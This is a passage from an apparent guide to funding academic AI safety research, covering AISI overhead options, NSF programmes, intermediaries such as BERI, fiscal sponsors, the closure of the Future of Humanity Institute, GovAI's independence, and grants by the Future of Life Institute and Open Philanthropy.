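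In the NSF programme, philanthropists gave money to the agency, which spent it under its usual rules. The Alignment Project is a coalition, so some terms depend on which partner pays. An academic who would rather not take money from an AI company, or whose university treats company money differently, should ask AISI which partner would pay before writing the full proposal.

#### Choosing an overhead option

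Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can claim no overhead, 20 per cent of the project's labour costs, or a figure they calculate themselves. AISI asks for no further documents with the 20 per cent option and can process the award much faster. If a university calculates its own figure, AISI reviews the calculation after the application succeeds and decides whether the amount is appropriate.

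Suppose a British university plans a project with £300,000 of labour costs and £100,000 of computing, travel and materials. The university puts the project's share of buildings and central services at £200,000, so the full cost is £600,000. The table compares the three options with the usual terms of UKRI and Coefficient Giving.

| Terms | Funder pays | University finds |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, no overhead | £400,000 | £200,000 |
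| Alignment Project, 20% of labour costs | £460,000 | £140,000 |
| Alignment Project, calculated, AISI accepts half | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Alignment Project, calculated, AISI accepts all | £600,000 | £0 |
| UKRI, 80% of full cost | £480,000 | £120,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, 10% of direct costs | £440,000 | £160,000 |

The 20 per cent option is therefore somewhat worse for the university than a normal UKRI grant, even though the Alignment Project pays all eligible costs. The calculated option is better than a UKRI grant if AISI accepts more than £80,000 of the overhead. Its extra paperwork is probably worthwhile for a project like this one, unless the university is content with the smaller amount and wants to start quickly.

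The comparison also depends on labour's share of direct costs. If labour were only £100,000 and computing and other costs were £300,000, overhead under the 20 per cent option would be £20,000, half of what Coefficient Giving would pay. The two amounts are equal when labour is half of direct costs.

American universities have more reason to calculate their own overhead figure. Harvard expects foreign governments to pay at least 68.5 per cent, which would be £274,000 on £400,000 of direct costs if no costs were exempt. The 20 per cent option would leave a Harvard professor £214,000 short. AISI pays only for overhead that supports the project, so it may not accept the whole of a US negotiated rate. The research office should therefore settle the figure before a professor accepts an award.

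Some smaller cost rules are easy to miss:

- AISI pays in pounds and converts foreign budgets at the exchange rate on the day of the application. If the pound then falls by 5 per cent against the dollar, a $500,000 budget loses $25,000, and the applicant cannot include a contingency to cover it.
- Applicants must subtract the resale value of equipment at the end of the project. If a £20,000 server will still be worth £8,000, they can claim £12,000.
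- More than half of the equipment's use must be for the project.

#### Newcomers and training

In its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, AISI welcomed people "just beginning to explore" alignment, because it wanted ideas from researchers who had never considered the subject. But its cost rules exclude training.

These two positions are compatible if the newcomer brings a skill from another field. A game theorist can start by proving theorems about AI systems and learn the background as she goes. A biologist who first needs six months to learn machine learning can't charge the course to the grant, and AISI pays for staff time only when it is spent directly on the research. She could instead work with a machine-learning researcher, whose salary or fees are eligible costs, or pay for the training with a personal grant from Coefficient Giving and then apply to a project funder.

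#### Whether it will reopen

When AISI announced the awards in early 2026, it expected to open another round that summer. But by mid-August, it had said in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

The computing that Nvidia promised British researchers in October can't replace a grant, because it won't pay salaries. An academic with a project ready should watch AISI's grants page but apply elsewhere in the meantime. A professor who put off applying in the spring to wait for the second round has already lost several months.

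### Canada, ARIA and the European Union

Canada's AI safety institute contributed up to $1 million to the Alignment Project through CIFAR (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). The money was for Canadian research, but applicants for it used the same call and deadline as everyone else and could request up to £1 million per project. Amazon Web Services offered the whole programme up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. In March 2026 CIFAR announced separate awards worth just over $1 million for research on the social side of AI safety.

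ARIA also has its own programme, Safeguarded AI, which aims to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. It suits mathematicians and computer scientists who work on formal proofs better than it suits most AI safety academics.

The European Union supports AI research mainly through its general research programme, Horizon Europe, whose calls sometimes cover the reliability and trustworthiness of AI. It normally pays overhead at a flat 25 per cent of direct costs, excluding subcontracts. On €400,000 of direct costs this comes to €100,000, which is more than philanthropic funders of AI safety usually pay, and applicants do not have to justify the figure. But most Horizon Europe research projects need partners in several countries, and an academic usually needs months to form a consortium.

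### Applying to general research programmes

Governments spend far more on AI research in general than on AI safety. In one announcement, NSF, Capital One and Intel committed $100 million to five national AI research institutes and a central hub, five times the total for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The Alignment Project's £27 million is roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

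| Programme | Total | Awards | Longest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m over two years | About 18 planned | 4 years |
| Alignment Project | £27m | 60 | 4 to 6 months at first, later up to 2 years |
| NSF's general computing programme | $280m per cycle | 400 to 600 planned | 4 years |
| US defence grants for university teams, 2026 | $150m | 20 | 5 years |

The figures for Future CoRe, the general computing programme, come from Granted AI's *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026*, which gives a maximum of $1 million over four years. Granted AI is a commercial service, so applicants should check the terms with NSF. The $280 million is 28 times the $10 million a year for safe learning systems.

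An American academic who wants a long award with full overhead may therefore do best to present her safety research as ordinary computer science. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, part of its 2026 budget request, lists the explainability and robustness of AI decisions among the subjects the agency would support. Interpretability and reliability research can fit that description. Work on attacks and misuse may suit NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, which has regular target dates in September and January. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had excluded research on defending systems against attackers, so the security programme was already the natural place for it.

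Large teams can also consider the defence department's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*, the 2026 awards average about $7.5 million over five years. The military chooses the subjects, and only 20 of the 451 teams that submitted initial papers won awards, so the programme is a poor choice for a group whose topic does not closely match one of those subjects.

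In August 2026, NSF announced 12 new calls worth $1.5 billion across all the sciences (FedScoop, *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*). The money depends on Congress, and NSF has cancelled some existing awards during the current administration. Researchers can request up to five years of support if the science justifies it (ExecutiveGov, *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*). NSF wants fewer and simpler calls, so applicants should check that an older programme is still open before writing a proposal for it.

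The main disadvantage of a general programme is that its reviewers may have no interest in the risks from advanced AI. They may think a proposal to stop future systems from deceiving people is speculative. A professor might do better with a proposal to detect when a language model's stated reasoning differs from the computation that produced its answer, which reviewers can judge as a technical problem in existing systems. She could also use a small philanthropic grant to get the first results and include them in her NSF proposal, as long as she tells each funder about the other.

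## Working through an outside non-profit, or leaving the university

An academic whose university is slow to hire people or buy equipment can sometimes ask an outside non-profit to do it. The funder pays the non-profit, known as an intermediary, which spends the money for the research group. The money never enters the university's accounts, so the university charges no overhead on it and the research office has no agreement to negotiate.

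A group can also leave the university and become a non-profit itself. The team that is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left Oxford in 2021. It had been the largest team in the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied large-scale risks to humanity. FHI stayed at Oxford and closed in 2024.

### How an intermediary works

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US charity that helps university researchers who work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017 and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Most of its collaborations are on AI.

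Suppose a professor needs a software engineer for three months. Her university would have to create a post, fit it into a pay scale and probably advertise it. With BERI, the steps are roughly these:

1. The professor applies to become a collaborator. BERI accepts both research groups and individual academics.
2. A funder gives BERI money, either for its work in general or for the professor's group in particular.
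3. The professor finds an engineer and tells BERI what the work is, how long it will take and what it will cost.
4. BERI checks that the work fits its charitable purpose, signs the contract and pays the engineer.
5. The engineer works with the professor's group, and BERI keeps the accounts and reports to the funder.

BERI's director, posting as sawyer (2022), gave examples of such jobs in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* They included hiring a web developer or copy editor, paying contractors abroad, paying for monthly software subscriptions and buying from a supplier that the university doesn't use. BERI once hired a research assistant for a month on two days' notice. In its 2023 call for applications, it also offered equipment, food and an Uber account for travel. BERI charged academics nothing for its help.

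In April 2026, for example, BERI advertised for an assistant for a Princeton laboratory that studies robot safety. The assistant would work remotely for 10 hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, for six months at first, with an extension if the laboratory raised more money. The first six months would cost about $9,100 to $13,000. A university can employ someone on those terms, but creating the post may take as much work as creating a full-time one.

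### BERI's growth and its collaborators

In its early years, BERI offered flexible funding, services and equipment to a few large groups. BERI's *Mission* (2021) lists FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a UC Berkeley centre that works on making AI systems act on human preferences. A centre like CHAI can keep its students and professors on Berkeley's payroll and ask BERI for an engineer or software that would be awkward to get through Berkeley.

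BERI had provided just over $1 million of support in total by April 2021 and over $6 million by the summer of 2023. In January 2024 it was working with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff, up from one a year earlier. BERI says it now has more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, though some may not be with university groups. It also says it exceeded $8.26 million in grants in 2025, but doesn't specify whether it received or paid out that money.

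This growth depends on donors, because academics don't pay for BERI's help. By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later gave BERI another $70,000 to take on more university groups in 2024. Open Philanthropy, which limits universities to 10 per cent overhead, was therefore paying separately for administrative help to university researchers.

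Some research groups receive Open Philanthropy funding through both their university and an intermediary. For UC Berkeley's InterACT Lab, Open Philanthropy gave $775,000 to the university and $59,400 to BERI, about 7 per cent of the total. The split was even more uneven for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Open Philanthropy gave Oxford $5.4 million and gave BERI $35,000 for the initiative's research activities.

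BERI's main weakness is that it is small. In April 2026 it was hiring a deputy director to handle finance, legal matters, contractors and several other areas, which it said would be five or six jobs at a larger organisation. The deputy would also eventually run BERI. An academic who relies on BERI to pay a contractor every month should ask who makes the payments when the person responsible is away.

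### What BERI's users think

In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people, at least one from each of the 14 university collaborations it had at the time. It received 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents estimated that:

- 35 per cent of the projects BERI helped would probably not have happened without it
- 54 per cent would have happened, but more slowly or with more work for the researchers
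- 1 per cent became slower or more difficult because of BERI

The remaining 10 per cent or so would presumably have gone just as well without BERI. The last figure in the list comes from only 23 people; 22 answered zero and one answered 20 per cent. The averages also give every respondent equal weight, so someone with two projects counts as much as someone with twenty.

These results are favourable, but BERI chose mainly people it had helped recently, who were receiving a free service and stood to benefit if it continued. The 30 people who did not reply may have been less enthusiastic. Even if none of them would have credited BERI with any project, the first figure would fall only to about 17 per cent and the second to about 26 per cent, and BERI's help would still have been useful.

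It is harder to know what would have happened without BERI, because a professor who never asked her university to hire the engineer can only guess how long that would have taken. The survey also didn't measure how valuable the projects were, so the 35 per cent could include both a website and an important paper. It is good evidence that users found BERI quick and pleasant to deal with, but weaker evidence of how much research BERI made possible. It also predates most of BERI's growth, which may have changed the service.

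One respondent complained that BERI's help ended when they left an eligible organisation, which meant moving the work to another provider. A postdoc who expects to change jobs should ask BERI whether its support would continue at the new employer.

### Fiscal sponsors and their fees

BERI provides extra services to groups already based at a university. A fiscal sponsor goes further and becomes the legal home of a whole project. The funder pays the sponsor, which holds the money, runs the payroll and files the tax returns. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe the usual arrangement, in which the project legally belongs to Ashgro and the project leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro specialises in AI safety and works with people in most countries.

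NYLPI's *Nonprofit Toolkit* (2020), a legal guide for community groups, puts sponsors' fees at generally no more than 10 per cent of donations, sometimes plus a set-up charge. Sponsors in AI safety charge fees within this range. The table shows how much of a $200,000 grant would remain after each sponsor's fees, with a capped foundation award at Harvard for comparison.

| Who receives the grant | Charge | Left for the project |
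|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5 to 10% of the project's income | $180,000 to $190,000 |
| SparkWell | 7% | About $186,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | About $187,000 |
| Harvard, with the funder paying 10% | 15% of direct costs, partly through the professor's salary | About $173,000 |

SparkWell's fee, according to *Announcing SparkWell*, covers monthly check-ins and advice as well as the financial work.

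The sponsors look cheaper than Harvard by up to about $17,000, but they don't provide an office, a library or a computing cluster. Renting one desk at $500 a month for two years would cost $12,000. Sponsorship saves the most money for people who work from home or whose university still lets them use its buildings.

Sponsors are also selective. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis asks for projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, have strong prospects of funding and can start within six months. It promises a decision within two weeks of the first call. The researchers still have to raise the money and recruit their own team. Small projects have a better chance with Ashgro, which lists a single independent researcher with a grant as a strong candidate.

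A sponsor must ensure that a project spends its money on charitable purposes, so it can refuse an expense. Ashgro, for example, cannot let a project support a candidate for office and limits how much the project can do to influence legislation, which matters to researchers in AI policy. Sponsors vary considerably in how closely they supervise their projects, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025). Before signing, a researcher should ask who would keep the money, equipment and project name if she moved to another sponsor.

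### Employment, visas and the university's rules

A researcher without a university post can become the sponsor's employee. The sponsor then deducts her tax and pays the employer's share of payroll tax, which solves one problem with personal grants. It may also offer health insurance, though the project has to pay for it.

A professor who took a second job with a sponsor would need her university's permission, and the hours might exceed its limit on outside work. BERI's model suits her better because she stays a university employee and BERI pays only for other people and for purchases.

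Immigration rules still apply to people paid through an intermediary. A postdoc on an H-1B visa at an American university can't also take a salary from BERI or Ashgro unless that organisation gets separate approval to employ her. Foreign students usually need permission for paid work off campus, and a job with an intermediary may count as off-campus work even if the student does it in her own laboratory. A contractor who stays in her own country doesn't need an American visa, which is one reason BERI's ability to pay people abroad is useful.

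Someone on an intermediary's payroll doesn't automatically get a university account. She may need to register as a visitor before she can use the cluster or enter the building, and universities often restrict who can handle confidential data or run experiments on human subjects. The professor should arrange access and permissions before the contract starts, since an engineer on a three-month contract who waits a month for a login loses a third of her time. A server that an intermediary buys does not belong to the university unless the intermediary donates it, and the university's technicians may refuse to connect or repair it.

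Universities also have rules about research money that doesn't come through them. These vary, but three are common:

- Academics must submit a proposal through the university if the research uses its staff or facilities. This usually rules out paying for the professor's own working time through an intermediary.
- Academics must report outside interests. A professor who sits on the intermediary's board, or wants it to hire a relative, has a conflict of interest to declare.
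- Applicants for US federal grants must list other support for their research. This can include staff or equipment that somebody else pays for, so help from an intermediary may belong on the form.

The research office is more likely to accept an intermediary that pays for a copy editor than one that receives most of a laboratory's income. The first saves the office's staff work, but the second deprives the university of overhead while it still provides the building.

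### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI is the best-known case of an AI safety group in conflict with its university. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with three years of funding. It became part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, took up AI safety around 2011 and grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

At the end, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was limited by hiring rather than money. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter from the largest donation in the faculty's history. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, much of the £13.3 million went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it.

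Sandberg also describes a joke among the staff, who measured paperwork in a unit called "the Oxford". One Oxford was the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. At three minutes an email, that is about two working days. The staff presumably remembered this grant because it was unusually bad, but it shows how much work can remain after approval.

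FHI also lost at least one project because of the delays. Jan Kulveit, a researcher there, had led a forecasting project in the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers. The journalist Tom Ough, who interviewed many former staff, describes this in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). BERI pays outside engineers and FHI was one of its collaborators, so an intermediary might have saved the project.

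An intermediary could not have solved the Future of Humanity Institute's larger problem. From 2020 the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. It occasionally lifted the freeze after negotiations, but researchers left as their contracts ended, and by June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement.

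#### The university's side

Oxford told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for research, had decided to close the institute, and recognised its contribution. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave was a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The chair of the faculty declined an interview.

Most of the detail therefore comes from people on one side of the dispute. Sandberg warns that his account is not complete or unbiased. All the former staff Ough spoke to believed the faculty meant the freeze to hold the institute back, but they had no direct knowledge of the faculty's reasons.

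The same people describe faults on FHI's side. Sandberg writes that it invested too little in university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford and failed to reorganise itself as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, says being uncooperative did FHI serious harm. Staff travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email. They once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, and the faculty had to pay the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter that criticised Bostrom for neglecting the relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom says this set FHI back by about a year.

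In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and his recent apology for it. In August it concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before it became public, but the suspension left FHI without a director for seven months when the institute was already weak.

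FHI was also an odd fit for a philosophy faculty. It had grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint a senior person from another discipline. The faculty valued papers in leading philosophy journals, which many of FHI's staff had little interest in writing.

The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional research centre, survived under the same faculty, so Oxford's rules alone do not explain what happened. The simplest explanation is that the faculty had few administrators, the institute needed many, and poor relations gave the faculty little reason to make the effort. Sandberg's remark about administrative capacity and the university's reason, as Bostrom reports it, both fit this. Overhead may have made matters worse. If Open Philanthropy's usual cap applied, the £13.3 million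 grant included at most about £1.2 million of overhead. Universities normally collect overhead only as they spend the grant, so the hiring freeze would have held back income that could have paid for more administrators.

To save FHI, senior staff considered hiring a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the physics faculty and leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued the connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had ended the institute in 2019 or 2020.

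### Why GovAI left

GovAI began as FHI's programme on how governments and companies should manage AI. Sandberg writes that it left in 2021 to escape restrictions imposed by the faculty. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* reports more specifically that its director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior job at the AI company DeepMind, and the university would not let him hold both posts. GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment, so it became independent.

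The two accounts are compatible. GovAI had already considered setting up a non-profit, because administrative costs would be much lower and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Several people who planned to join the new organisation still needed Oxford's approval, so GovAI had good reason to announce the move politely.

GovAI left the university gradually. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, was its temporary fiscal sponsor. When GovAI relaunched, it was in the same building as FHI, and its acting director, Ben Garfinkel, was still a research fellow at FHI. By July 2022 GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

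Independence also meant that GovAI had to manage conflicts of interest itself. One reader of the first announcement objected that a DeepMind employee would help to lead an organisation that studied the regulation of companies like DeepMind. A university would have had established procedures for this, but GovAI had to write its own, which were on its new website when it relaunched. Dafoe became its president, an advisory role, instead of co-leading it as originally planned.

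### Staying, using an intermediary or leaving

| | Stay in the university | Stay and use an intermediary | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the team | The university | The university, with the intermediary paying extra staff | The new non-profit, or a fiscal sponsor at first |
| Cost of administration | Overhead, with a possible shortfall | Overhead on the university's share; BERI's help is free | A sponsor's fee of 5 to 10%, or the group's own office |
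| Speed of hiring | Often months | Days or weeks for contractors | Up to the group |
| Doctoral students | Yes | Yes | Only through a partner university |
| Main danger | Delay, or a faculty that stops cooperating | The support ends or the university objects | The group runs out of money |

Most professors are better off staying at the university and using an intermediary for small, urgent or unusual jobs. Their students need degrees, and their own salaries and reputations depend on the university. The InterACT Lab, which has its main grant at Berkeley and a small one at BERI, is a sensible model. A professor with a new grant might apply to BERI right away, before she has an engineer waiting for a contract.

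Leaving makes more sense for a group with few students and little need for laboratories, especially if it works on policy and its members already have jobs elsewhere. GovAI met both conditions. A group of experimental computer scientists would have to replace its computing resources, and its junior members might not follow if they wanted academic careers.

The timing of a departure also matters. GovAI left with a team, a director and willing funders. FHI's staff were still discussing whether to leave after many of their colleagues had gone and there was much less to move. A group already having trouble with its university can use a fiscal sponsor to test independence on one project. If the project goes well, the group has a working payroll and a record with funders before anyone resigns.

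## Which academics took AI safety money

Most academics who take AI safety money stay at their universities and don't use an intermediary, but the funders' terms may affect which academics take it. A professor with a full laboratory, some spare money and an accommodating research office can accept a short grant with low overhead, while a new lecturer without any of these may not bother to apply. Funders publish many of their awards, which allows a rough check of whether this happens.

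### The 2015 round

The Future of Life Institute ran the first peer-reviewed grant programme for AI safety in 2015, with money from Elon Musk. About 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total, and the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to write full proposals (Future of Life Institute, 2015). It chose 37 of them, or about one in eight of the original applicants.

The institute has published different totals for these awards. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, while the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, its current page on the round, gives $6.5 million. The individual awards in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million, which is the figure behind this table:

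| Type of award | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects at universities | 25 | $3.92m | $157,000 |
| Research projects elsewhere | 7 | $0.84m | $119,000 |
| A research centre at Oxford, under Nick Bostrom | 1 | $1.50m | $1.5m |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45m | $112,000 |

Bostrom's centre received more than a fifth of the money. Stanford had four of the 25 university projects, and Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford had two each. Thirteen other universities, including Oregon State, Denver, Padua and Melbourne, had one each, so the grants did not go only to the richest institutions.

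Judging by their titles and summaries, about 20 of the 25 university projects were in computer science. The clearest exceptions were Peter Asaro's work at the New School on legal liability for autonomous systems, Heather Roff's at Denver on human control of weapons, and Michael Webb's at Stanford on the economic effects of AI. The grants for these three averaged $110,000. Some computer scientists also worked with other disciplines. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke, for example, drew on philosophy and psychology to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements.

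The institute did not publish the recipients' career stages, but they ranged from doctoral students to senior academics. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* mentions Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American AI association, and Manuela Veloso, a past president, who received $200,000 each. Francesca Rossi, president of the international AI conference, received $275,000. Webb received $76,318 and Paul Christiano received $50,000 while both were doctoral students. The largest project award, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

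#### How the money shaped the projects

The institute planned to fund teams for up to three years. Musk's money had to be spent evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants asked for about the same amount each year, so a one-year project used first-year money and left the institute with too few projects to use the later years' money.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which could pay for shorter projects. It also asked some applicants to spread one or two years of funding over a longer period, and many agreed.

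The awards were also small. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says that many of the projects lasted three years and had an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. The institute funded them through a series of one-year grants, which recipients said made it harder to plan their hiring and to get their universities to approve it.

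Some applicants were confused by the 15 per cent limit on overhead and didn't know when, or whether, to negotiate it with their universities. The institute also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Ten of the 32 research projects received less than that, but without the rejected budgets it is impossible to say whether the advice was right.

Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because the application was long and the sums were modest. They stayed in, but others dropped out between the two stages, including some from leading institutions whose proposals Open Philanthropy considered strong. It suspects that the terms contributed to this, but it never had the chance to ask those applicants why they left. It also suspects that the withdrawals may help explain why deep learning, already the most active part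 of AI research, was somewhat under-represented.

#### The funders' influence on the list

Open Philanthropy also influenced the choice of projects. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy believes the ten would probably not have advanced without him.

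Open Philanthropy also counted eight grants to people or organisations in the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects without the grants. Overall, it judged that the panel had chosen on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety. Open Philanthropy helped fund the round and had a representative on the panel, so its assessment was not independent.

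### Open Philanthropy's grants to universities

Open Philanthropy later made much larger grants to individual professors. The table shows seven awards, which are examples and not a complete list.

| Recipient | Amount | Length | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford, 2017 | $1,337,600 | 4 years | $334,400 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford, 2021 | $1,500,000 | 3 years | $500,000 |
| Shibani Santurkar, Stanford, 2021 | $330,792 | 3 years | $110,264 |
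| Clark Barrett and a student, Stanford | $153,820 | Not stated | |
| Samet Oymak, Michigan | $100,000 | Not stated | |
| Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, Texas | $885,000 (gift) | 2 years | $442,500 |
| Scott Aaronson, Texas, 2025 | $1,650,000 | 3 years | $550,000 |

The funder's own pages confirm all of these awards except Santurkar's. The source for that one is Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research (Shibani Santurkar)*, which reproduces the funder's text.

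Liang, a specialist in machine learning and language, is the best example of a professor whom a funder supported for years. He received $255,160 in the 2015 round, the third-largest project award. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave him a $25,000 planning grant to cover his time on its application process. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, the main grant followed in May and paid for about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend about a fifth of his research time on the work, which included making machine learning systems resistant to attacks and able to recognise what they don't know.

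Open Philanthropy and its advisers disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about which problems mattered most. They left the research agenda fairly open and planned to talk to him roughly every six months. They were optimistic about renewing the grant, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy funded him for another three years, partly to train younger researchers. Together, the consecutive grants of four and three years were long enough for a student to start and finish a doctorate, even in the United States.

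Oymak's grant was for research on AI control and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult to check directly). Open Philanthropy does not give the grant's length. Under the earlier pay assumptions, $100,000 would cover a postdoc for less than a year. Barrett's grant was similar in size, and Open Philanthropy named Scott Viteri as the student who would work with him.

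Tarsney is a philosopher who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Knox is a computer scientist who studies how to specify what people want from a system that learns by trial and error. Good Ventures describes their $885,000 as a gift for research and building up the field. The money apparently also supports the AI + Human Objectives Institute, a two-year initiative that Knox co-leads. According to *Cross-Cutting Edge*, a UT Austin article about the university's researchers, the institute brings academics together with the wider AI safety community.

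Grants for a professor's research sometimes go to an intermediary. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* records that Open Philanthropy paid BERI $40,000 over three years for a project led by Samuel Bowman of New York University to develop a dataset for alignment research.

### Scott Aaronson's route into AI safety

Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at Texas who spent about 25 years studying what quantum computers can and can't do. His field, computational complexity, is the study of how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. It relies on mathematical proof, so he had no background in training models when he started working on AI safety.

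In 2022 Aaronson took leave to work at OpenAI on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. When he announced the move, he asked what complexity theory could contribute to making AI systems do what people want, and said he didn't know. He planned to stay for a year but stayed for two, on what became the Superalignment team.

One of his projects, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023), was a watermark for text written by a language model. The model's choice of words carries a statistical signal that readers don't notice but a detector can find. OpenAI never released it, partly because it feared losing customers, according to Aaronson. He says Google DeepMind now uses something very similar.

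Open Philanthropy's grant to Texas followed in 2025. Good Ventures describes it as support for research where AI safety and complexity theory meet. In his announcement, Aaronson, in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, planned to build a group of students and postdocs to work on three main topics:

- the interpretability of neural networks
- cryptographic backdoors, or hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model so that others can't find it
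- out-of-distribution generalisation, or how a model behaves in situations unlike its training data

He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone in alignment could bring a theoretical problem. He was already working closely with the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley organisation founded by his former student Christiano.

The grant appears to include 10 per cent overhead, which would leave $500,000 a year for direct costs. Two postdocs at $104,000 each, including benefits, and four students at $70,000 each would cost $488,000 of that. Theorists need little equipment, so they can spend nearly all of the money on people. A group that trains large models could hire fewer people with the same amount.

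Aaronson already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates working in this area, so research could begin at once. He invited postdocs to start as early as August. New doctoral students were to apply in December and would normally arrive in autumn 2026. If the grant began when he announced it, less than two years would remain when they arrived.

Aaronson works on theory mainly because of an argument that Ilya Sutskever and others made to him when he joined OpenAI. In most engineering, "we tried it and it worked" is good enough, but safety research has to deal with cases nobody has tried, and a proof could cover some of them. He expects theory to contribute less than experiments, and says that, since he isn't much of a software engineer, his main alternatives would be moral philosophy or political advocacy.

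One reader of Aaronson's announcement worried that theoretical computer scientists were choosing topics that looked important because practitioners had been so successful. Aaronson replied that theory had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth finding out whether it could help with alignment. This is a good reason to try, but it does not show that theory will help, because modern cryptography began with problems that theorists could define exactly, and alignment has few of those.

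Aaronson has not given up quantum computing. When he announced the grant, he had also applied for several grants in that field, but he feared that cuts at the National Science Foundation would make them hard to get. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he described his alignment work as "moonlighting".

He moved to AI safety through a job at a company and received the grant after leaving that job, so money alone doesn't explain his change of subject. The grant allowed him to continue the work at a university and bring students into it.

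### Testing whether the terms select the recipients

If funding terms determine which academics take AI safety money, those who take it should be more likely than others to have existing staff, discretionary money, permissive universities and budgets that mainly support students.

The prediction that recipients would already have staff fits the awards well. Aaronson had students, and Barrett's grant named one. Many of the 2015 awards, at about $60,000 a year, could not have paid for even one new student, so the recipients probably used people they already had or worked on the projects themselves. But most established computer science professors have students, including those who never apply for safety grants. The prediction holds only if funded professors had more staff than similar professors without funding, and the lists of winners aren't enough to establish that.

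Neither funders nor universities publish how much discretionary money a professor has. The small awards in 2015 suggest that many recipients had other funding, though it could have been another grant rather than discretionary money. Liang's $25,000 planning grant suggests that even a Stanford professor may need to be paid for the time a long application takes.

**Permissive universities.** Stanford and Texas both have several awards, and the amounts suggest that they accepted Open Philanthropy's overhead limit. If a grant includes the full 10 per cent, dividing it by 1.1 gives the direct costs:

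| Award | Total | Total ÷ 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, 2017 | $1,337,600 | $1,216,000 |
| Santurkar, 2021 | $330,792 | $300,720 |
| Aaronson, 2025 | $1,650,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Stanford, cybersecurity benchmark | $2,937,000 | $2,670,000 |
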